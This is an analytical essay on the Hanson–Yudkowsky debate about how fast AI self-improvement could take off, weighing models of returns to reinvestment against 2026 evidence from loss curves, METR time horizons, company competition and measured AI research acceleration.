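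The remaining dispute was about intelligence above the human level. Yudkowsky claimed that returns had not diminished up to that level and probably would not for some time beyond it, because human thinking has so many visible flaws. He did not claim that they would never diminish. Scientists spend very little of their effort on key insights and much of it on red herrings or on defending silly ideas. He estimated that correcting this would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. The flaws are good evidence that better minds are possible, but Hanson is right that we can learn little from them about how hard those minds are to design.

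### Returns on better thinking

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to build faster hardware, larger brains or better algorithms. He kept the multiplication factor k from his nuclear analogy and described three cases.

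When k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. If an AI that puts in w units of work gains only log(w), for example, reinvesting that gain barely increases the next one. Starting with 1,000 units and using natural logarithms, the successive gains are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. When k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy but no single project dominates, a view Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson. When k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, the result is a hard takeoff.

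That last condition comes from the example of the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. About 0.6 percent of its neutrons came out late, so the reaction doubled every two minutes instead of every tenth of a second. Fermi let it run for twenty-eight minutes and shut it down. Yudkowsky argued that Fermi could do this safely because he understood uranium, and that nobody understands thinking nearly so well. But the reactor is also a counterexample to "flatline or FOOM", because the late neutrons, one slow part of the loop, kept growth slow enough for people to manage.

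Yudkowsky expected an AI, unlike uranium, to work around its slow parts. It would choose whatever investment grew fastest, and a gain of 0.1 percent an hour, constantly reinvested, compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year. An AI would therefore rewrite its own code before trying to build a chip factory. He accepted that improvements from rewriting code would eventually reach a limit, so his scenario depends on the AI becoming very capable before then.

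Yudkowsky also answered the argument from base rates more fully than he had in 2008, listing processes with very different returns. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points, so returns diminish steeply. Yet better software let a later program outrate Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, by about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power. Scientists publish exponentially more papers, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than in the forty years before. He concluded that no single law of growth covers all these cases, and that AI's curve is not a random draw from past ones. He argued that it is more useful to ask what caused each curve and whether the same causes would operate in an AI.

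He drew on the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that an observed trend can break when the behavior behind it changes. Economists had found that unemployment fell when inflation rose, but the pattern shifted once the Federal Reserve tried to exploit it and people came to expect inflation. Similarly, a trend in computer speeds produced by human engineers might not last once the engineers were much faster.

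Forecasters who rely on past cases also disagree about which ones to use. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the arrival of superhuman AI to Moore's Law, Hanson compared it to farming and industry, and an online commenter compared it to past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky thought base rates work well for this year's Christmas shopping, which is much like last year's, but badly for something that differs from every past case more than those cases differ from each other. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's forecast in weeks, but it weakens the hockey-stick post less, because Hanson used base rates there mainly to show that a set of models cannot supply a probability. People can also disagree about causes, as Yudkowsky admitted, and complicated causal models are hard to test on so little data.

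Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's model of an AI economy included more workers but not faster or better-designed ones. Ten chimpanzees cannot replace one human researcher, so he expected better minds to matter far more than additional ones. Commenting on a draft, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he thought it was negligible, and that every model has to leave out important things. Yudkowsky agreed but thought these omissions all pushed the forecast toward slower growth.

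Yudkowsky's own evidence for high returns still came mainly from human evolution. He judged that intelligence had grown in proportion to the total pressure of natural selection, or moderately faster. If an AI took over the work of selection and met the same returns, its p would be 1 or moderately higher. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and could be slow. At 1.1 it explodes, but only after ten units of time, and the history of evolution doesn't show whether a unit is an hour or a decade. Yudkowsky also thought the difficulty of engineering a mind was almost certainly different from the difficulty of evolving one. He conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions, and proposed that both sides write down their curves for returns and state which the historical record rules out.

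## The argument set against AI progress up to December 2026

The day before Hanson published the hockey-stick post, Yudkowsky listed the courses AI development could take if his own analysis was right. Programmers with only partial insight might build a program that thought worse than they did but much faster, and it might then improve itself past them. He thought it possible, but less likely, that programmers would build an AI that couldn't rewrite itself, then bring it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He said that outcome would count against him to some degree.

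Yudkowsky also ruled out a self-improving AI that climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. He ruled out a scenario in which programmers push an AI past very smart humans while it hardly modifies itself, and it then keeps improving smoothly with no intelligence explosion. He also rejected what he took to be Hanson's scenario, in which many specialized AIs, none better overall than a person, trade knowledge and skills and speed up the whole economy together.

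The smooth climb past very smart humans is the closest of these to what has happened. Companies first pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach it to solve problems and write code. People have directed this work for years, with steadily more computing power. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article on measuring AI progress, links to news that an OpenAI model has disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous open problem in topology. Models reached that level without jumping from modest to overwhelming ability within weeks.

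AI models' abilities are still very uneven, though. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In another test, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yudkowsky expected the real FOOM only once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, and a model that can't design a useful evaluation has probably not reached that level. The smooth climb so far therefore counts against him about as much as he said it would, but it doesn't yet refute his stronger claim.

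He was right that AIs would not be narrow specialists, since companies now sell a single model for programming, mathematics and conversation.

### Earlier verdicts

In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that events had favored his views over Hanson's. A 2023 review on LessWrong scored their predictions and put Hanson slightly ahead. It favored Yudkowsky on Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson had thought promising, and on AI arriving before computer copies of human brains. It favored Hanson on whether AI designs would converge, so that one project's improvements would help others, and on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer. But between 2012 and 2020 the computing power used to train AI doubled about every six months, and most of the progress depended on that computing power.

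Commenters disputed several of these calls. Some pointed out that companies mostly retrain each model from scratch and cannot easily move knowledge between language models, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Another argued that modern AI papers sent back to 2008 would have helped researchers a great deal, even on the hardware of the time. One compared the debate to astrology, saying that people should not still be arguing about whether a clear prediction came true. The score is also weak evidence about the hockey-stick argument, because none of these predictions directly tests how fast a takeoff would be.

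Later work supports one claim Hanson made in 2011, that future AIs would owe their abilities mainly to vast mental content and computing resources. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. But Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that new designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible.

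### The shape of the curve

The graph that looks most like a hockey stick came from OpenAI in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), shows the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is left with, went from 2 percent to 14 percent. Techkoll puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

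The flat part of this curve is misleading about AI as a whole. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. The gains came from later stages of training, which it does not measure. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

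Techkoll also reports that two broad indexes of capability show no break in 2026 matching the sharp turn. METR researchers tentatively suggest that some models are better at using a longer output to work through a problem, which improves their scores on the indexes but not their loss.

The turn may also have an ordinary cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Anthropic has also published a loss curve, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's explanation, though the two companies used different test data.

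Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on its vertical axis. He has a point, since someone who had forecast the loss perfectly would still not have known what the models could do.

METR's time horizon is closer to a measure of useful work. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours, two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. Taken literally, those estimates imply a doubling every two months. But METR's 95 percent interval for the newer model ran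 from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the bottom of that range would mean almost no improvement.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allows for uncertainty in the human completion times, which changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent, although a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

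However, increasing the time horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AIs as tasks that take thirty, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Steady exponential growth in the time horizon could therefore hide changes in how fast the underlying ability is improving.

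The pace of progress probably did change, but earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, followed a straight line throughout.

These results fit poorly with Yudkowsky's keyhole argument. People can follow a doubling time of several months, and AI has kept roughly that pace for years. The reader Phil predicted this when he said that AI would start out inside the keyhole because people would be doing the work.

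Recent results also count against dismissing AI companies' forecasts as sales talk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that people would have done well to expect what the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen. Discounting the leaders' forecasts slightly worked better over this period than general skepticism, though eighteen months of fast progress doesn't test whether progress will explode.

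### Leaders and followers

Hanson expected gains to spread, and so far no company has kept a decisive lead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call". OpenAI led for three years after it released ChatGPT, but by early 2026 most insiders thought Anthropic had passed it in the areas that mattered.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments by a pseudonymous writer on AI, traces this in Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which put it in the lead. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and it caught up. If OpenAI's lead had compounded as Yudkowsky described, a rival that sped up a year later should have fallen further behind.

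Much of the knowledge is also public. Patel and Han could run their experiment only because researchers had published a new model design and a new dataset for each year they studied. Since the gains from data and design were mostly independent, anyone using the 2025 versions needed about 1/44 of the computing power needed with the 2019 versions.

But the leading companies also keep much of their work private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have more powerful models than the ones they sell and run them with far more computing power than customers can. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said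 it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

This resembles Hanson's imaginary UberTool, which kept its main improvements in-house. Two leading companies with similar capabilities are very different from Yudkowsky's single runaway AI, but they are also a much narrower group than the worldwide economy of inventors Hanson had in mind. The published evidence can't show how far ahead the two companies' unreleased models are, so it is weakest on the models where a local takeoff would begin.

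### Weak links in the economy

Economic growth has not jumped in the way Hanson predicted. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who took leave in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, offers an explanation in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper on AI and the economic future (Jones 2026). He models the economy as a chain of interdependent tasks, so the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the rest.

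Suppose a project has ten steps of equal length, and each must wait for the one before. If AI makes five of them instantaneous, the project goes twice as fast. If AI makes nine instantaneous, the project goes ten times as fast, and only speeding up the tenth step can make it any faster. Most of the benefit arrives only when AI takes over the last few steps.

Jones thinks that growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links, but that this could take decades. At 5 percent, output doubles in about fourteen years, whereas in Hanson's next growth mode it would double in weeks.

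The lack of a jump is only weak evidence against Hanson, who allowed a century for it. It is weaker still against Yudkowsky, in whose scenario an AI could improve inside one project long before it affected national output. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who describes AI as a "normal technology", also allows for a discontinuity. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that this description is correct until one occurs, and names recursive self-improvement as a possible example.

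### Returns to AI research

In 2008 nobody could measure how much AI helped to improve AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct attempt so far to measure this. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up.

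Nostalgebraist doubts this explanation. Anthropic's acceleration looks much like OpenAI's a year earlier, which nobody attributed to AI systems doing research because the models of the time were not good enough. Anthropic may instead have been late to large-scale reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection to the public evidence. METR has also seen confidential evidence that its critics have not, but it says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

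Other figures show that AI now does much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though it says full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, this means AI has more than doubled what an individual researcher gets done. However, the amount of code is a crude measure. Another METR note found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known benchmark's automated tests.

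Doubling the pace of AI progress may take much more than twice the research effort. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI helps with research work but doesn't directly supply more chips or data, and that the easiest ideas are found first. Linch concludes that AI must be speeding up the research work by far more than two times. But these same limits make an explosion harder to achieve. If the pace of progress rose only with the cube root of research effort, for example, it would take eight times the effort to double the pace and sixty-four times to quadruple it.

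Forethought's 2025 estimates use a number r, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1, which is equivalent to p being above 1 in the growth equation. Forethought considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Each doubling of software quality takes 11 percent less time than the last if r is 1.2, but nearly three times as long if r is 0.4. Forethought guessed that there was a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and a 20 percent chance that more than ten would.

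The philosopher David Thorstad is much more skeptical. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. The last objection depends on how performance is measured, because a steady gain on one scale can be an accelerating gain on another, as Fithian's work on time horizons shows. The objection about slow steps is harder to answer, since AI researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

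The measured speed-up doesn't settle whether AI progress will explode, because the pace could double once either at the start of an explosion or after a one-time improvement in method. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Hanson's warning applies to that extrapolation because it assumes the compounding without demonstrating it. But unlike the start-up's forecast, it starts from a measured change in the quantity that is expected to explode.

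Forecasters still disagree, but by less than Hanson and Yudkowsky did. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a November debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts it at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Hanson's 2008 estimate of below 1 percent was for a narrower event, a sudden takeoff by a single AI.
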